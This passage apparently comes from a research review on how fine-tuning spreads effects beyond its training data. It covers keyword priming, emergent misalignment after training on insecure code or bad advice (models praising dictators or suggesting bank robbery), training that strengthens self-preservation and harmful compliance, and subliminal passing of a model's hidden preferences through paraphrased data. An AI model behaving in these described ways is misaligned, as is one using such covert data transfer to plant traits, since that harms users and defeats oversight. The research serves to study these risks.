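This would explain why surprising keywords cause more priming, but it predicts a gradual increase with no threshold at one in a thousand. It also implies that memorisation and priming should rise together. Sun and colleagues tested this over the first five training steps and found that the two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, although surprise predicted priming in all three. They say the mechanism is still unknown. Where the word will turn up depends on the kernel rather than the size of the error.

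### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. They added "stepping stones", intermediate words that lead up to the keyword. For example, one text claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version says that the banana is a bright red-orange, not yellow, before using the word "vermilion". The keyword's probability before training rose sharply, and priming fell, while the models still memorised the original text.

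The texts were chosen for having the highest scores, so some of the fall could be chance, since extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated. But rewording the texts, shuffling their sentences and describing the consequences of the claim all reduced priming less than the stepping stones did, so the stepping stones probably caused part of the fall. The priming score cannot detect a shift to another word. The rewritten text might make the model more likely to call polluted water "red-orange", but the score would count only "vermilion". Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to related terms.

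Their other remedy removes part of the update instead of changing the text. After 20 batches, they compared the weights with their values before training, undid the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. They found this by accident, after seeing that keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both memorisation and priming, while keeping only the next 15% reduced priming. The table gives the approximate median fall in the priming score with each remedy.

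| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancelling the largest 8% of weight changes | 96% | 70% | 50% |

Memorisation stayed largely intact in all three models, and PaLM 2 was no worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Cancelling only 4% of the changes reduced priming mildly. Sun and colleagues do not know why the method works. Perhaps the smaller changes are specific to the text's context and so are enough to store it, while the largest ones make the keyword more likely in many contexts. Comparing how each group of changes affects the keyword's logit in the training text and in other prompts would test this.

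## Changes in behaviour far from the training text

Besides priming single words, fine-tuning can change how a model generally writes and answers, even when the subject differs from that of the training data.

### Topic, style and fact

When a model trains on many texts of one kind, most of the change in its predictions comes from their topic and style. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They then had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing one property at a time. For example, ChatGPT wrote three versions of an abstract about a rare tumour: a passage about financial fraud with the same structure, a casual description of the same tumour, and an academic abstract with false medical details. They rewrote 1,000 web texts in similar ways.

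The difference in average log-likelihood between two versions of a text measures how strongly a model prefers one topic, style or set of facts. Changes in topic and style preferences explained most of the improvement on biomedical abstracts and most of the decline on web text. Facts explained only a small part of either. Style affects far more tokens than facts do, so the models may still have learned many facts.

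The models learned topic and style quickly, often from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The shift towards them was largest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the model has little context. Training well under 0.1% of the weights with LoRA produced about the same shift as training all of them, but the models learned facts less well. A higher learning rate also increased the shift without teaching the models more facts. A paraphrase in the same style as the training text can therefore become more likely even if the model has learned nothing about its content.

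A model can also learn an old style of explanation more readily than the claims that go with it. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on astronomy texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The share of its continuations that gave premodern explanations rose from about 31% to 65%, and the share that endorsed an Earth-centred universe rose from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. Both shares roughly doubled, but most of the premodern explanations still did not include the claim that the Earth is at the centre. In a much smaller model, Earth-centred continuations did not increase.

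### Traces in unrelated text

The topic of the fine-tuning text can affect a model's activations even on unrelated web text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. The training data included documents about false facts, bad advice and word games. For each model, they averaged the change in the middle layer's activations over the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web texts.

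Adding a multiple of this average change to a model's activations made it write text similar to its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. An AI agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models when it had the results of this analysis and could try five prompts on them. Without the analysis, it succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

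Minder and colleagues suspect that this is overfitting. If every training text has the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When they cancelled the change in activations, three models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting web text.

Adding one web text for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces, although one small Llama model then learned the false facts less well. Models with broad chat training showed few traces or none. Some changes in behaviour far from the training text may therefore come from the narrow datasets that researchers use in experiments, and may be weaker when the training data are varied.

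### Implied authors and settings

Training texts can also share an implied author or period that none of them mentions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names made models act as if they were in the 19th century. The names include no dates, but people who used them probably wrote long ago.

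To find more cases like this, Ye and colleagues searched automatically for ordinary-looking training sets that produce one of eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona. Each set had about 150 prompts and answers. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set and kept the 6,575 that made the intended behaviour more frequent than in the original model. Of the sets that produced the 19th-century persona, 85% also did so in all five other models tested. The effect therefore depends largely on the data, although the rates were often modest and some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

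The best-known case of an implied author involves insecure code. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48. When the requests presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the harmful behaviour disappeared, which suggests that the author's apparent intention mattered.

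In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without insecure code, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not produce it. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

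Rates of harmful behaviour are hard to compare across experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that these rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in behaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security-course control in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version.

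Superficial properties of the data can also affect these results. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the harmful behaviour caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery but attributes most of it to a difference in response length. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly switch the models between harmful and harmless behaviour.

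### Competing explanations

One explanation, set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and later training selects among them. On this account, insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, 2026), so fine-tuning on such code makes the model more likely to respond as that character, whatever the subject.

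Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence in GPT-4o's activations, where a feature associated with toxic characters became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening this feature made the original model give harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced harmful answers in the fine-tuned models.

Before any harmful training, Nadaf found related directions by having a model process the same responses with instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. The intervention also prevented the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training data, so it does not show that a model can learn that behaviour without the broader effects.

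*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea that fine-tuning changes the model's character. It argues that the spread of harmful behaviour depends on the training data and can be predicted from how the original model represents that data. This resembles the kernel account, in which an update spreads to contexts that the model represents similarly to the training text. But when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, neither of their two measures predicted how the rate of harmful answers would change.

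The two explanations partly overlap, because a model might represent texts written by similar characters in similar ways. "Persona" would then describe what the texts have in common, and the kernel would describe how training on one text affects the model's predictions on the others.

### From the trained subject to other subjects

The rate of a behaviour on the trained subject can help predict its rate on another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. They found that the two rates approximately follow

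$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta \, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects but were similar across most models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so these changes reduced unsafe answers on other subjects mainly by weakening what the models learned on the trained subject.

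When a model was trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 if only the first three layers changed and 0.37 if only the last three did. If the rate of unsafe answers started at 50% on medical questions and 10% on home repairs, further training that raised the medical rate to 90% would raise the home-repair rate to about 32% with the first slope and 21% with the second. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rates on trained and untrained subjects were about the same.

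### Predicting changes in other traits

Training can also change traits that it does not target. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this for 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They used Qwen3.5 9B, its base version and the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. They tried to strengthen each trait with instructions, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. A language model then scored the answers on every trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the scores to log-odds.

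Across all methods, the other traits changed on average by typically about a quarter as much as the target trait (median ratio 0.27). The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the changes in other traits after supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructions to show the trait | 0.58 |
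| Average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral texts | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |
| Effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.58 for other traits' average effect shows that much of the change does not depend on the target. Hunter and colleagues call this part of the change drift. In Qwen3.5 9B, drift strongly resembled a return to the base model, as if fine-tuning had undone part of the earlier training that shaped Qwen's character.

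Some changes were specific to the trait being trained and hard to anticipate. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is at best incomplete, partly because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait affected other traits differently.

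Claude's correlation was modest, but language models can sometimes forecast side effects well. Ye and colleagues asked people and models to choose which of eight behaviours a training set would produce. A version of GPT-5.6 chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets produced several of the behaviours. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model's score fell to 57%, the researchers' to 21%, and the score expected from guessing to 12.5%.

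### Whether weak symmetry contradicts the first-order account

The first-order effect of a plain gradient step is symmetric, so the correlation of 0.18 in the reverse direction might seem to count against it. But the symmetry applies to the log-likelihoods of two fixed texts, while Hunter and colleagues trained on demonstrations and measured the scores of newly generated answers. Write L_A for the loss on demonstrations of trait A and m_A for the gradient of the model's average score on that trait. The first-order effects in the two directions are then

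$$\Delta_{A \to B} \approx -\eta \, m_B \cdot \nabla L_A \qquad \Delta_{B \to A} \approx -\eta \, m_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The two effects need not be equal, because they involve four different gradients. In reinforcement learning, however, the score is also the training objective, so the gradient ∇L_A is roughly −m_A and both effects are approximately η m_A · m_B. This could explain why the reverse effect was a much better predictor for reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56. Hunter and colleagues did not measure these gradients, so the explanation is untested.

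The number of training steps is a less convincing explanation for the difference. A single pass through 50 demonstrations in batches of eight takes about seven steps, while the reinforcement learning runs lasted up to 15. However, a few large steps can break the symmetry, and the optimiser can break it from the first step.

Drift would also make the effects asymmetric. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model claim sentience more often, training for cooperation will do so too, but training the model to claim sentience need not make it more cooperative. Ceiling effects also cause asymmetry, since a trait that already scores close to 100 can hardly rise. Hunter and colleagues left out the clearest ceiling effects. They ran each experiment only once, so random variation may also have lowered the correlation.

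Nadaf tested the first-order account more directly by calculating, before fine-tuning, how the first optimiser step would change the log-likelihood of harmful answers relative to harmless ones. Across questions, the predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation held for up to 375 steps. Most of this correlation came from predicting which questions are easily affected by any training. The difference between insecure code and the course version was only about 7% of their shared effect, and ordinary chat data pushed the model in the same direction more strongly than insecure code did. The first step therefore predicts the general shift much better than the particular effect of insecure code.

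### Paraphrases written by a biased model

Fine-tuning a model on paraphrases can pass on a preference of the model that wrote them, even if the paraphrases preserve the original meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They removed paraphrases that mentioned the animal or that a second model did not rate as faithful. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it in 50 ways what its favourite animal was. They trained a control copy on paraphrases of the same sentences that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the instruction to love an animal.

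| Animal | Increase over the control, unrelated sentences | Increase over the control, sentences critical of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the preference carried over even though the paraphrased sentences criticised the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain this, because the control paraphrases of the same sentences did not significantly increase the preference for dolphins. Two texts with the same meaning can therefore train a model differently, depending on their source.

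The first-order account suggests how this could work. Training a model on its own samples would not push it in any consistent direction, but the instruction to love dolphins slightly changes the model's predictions, even in sentences about microscopes. Training a copy without the instruction on text the instructed model writes should push the copy towards the same predictions, and the weights that change may also affect its answers about animals.

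Two other studies support parts of this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gave a model a trait by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Models trained on its output learned the vector even when they did not visibly acquire the trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied a network that classifies images of digits. The gradient for the training task stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for an unintended trait throughout training, and this alignment contributed to the network acquiring the trait.

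Gisler and colleagues used the same model to write the paraphrases and to learn from them, so the preference may not transfer as well between different models. They also relied on language models to check the paraphrases. In a second check, fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases examined had softened or reversed criticism. That is probably too few to explain the effect, but subtler differences in meaning may have remained.
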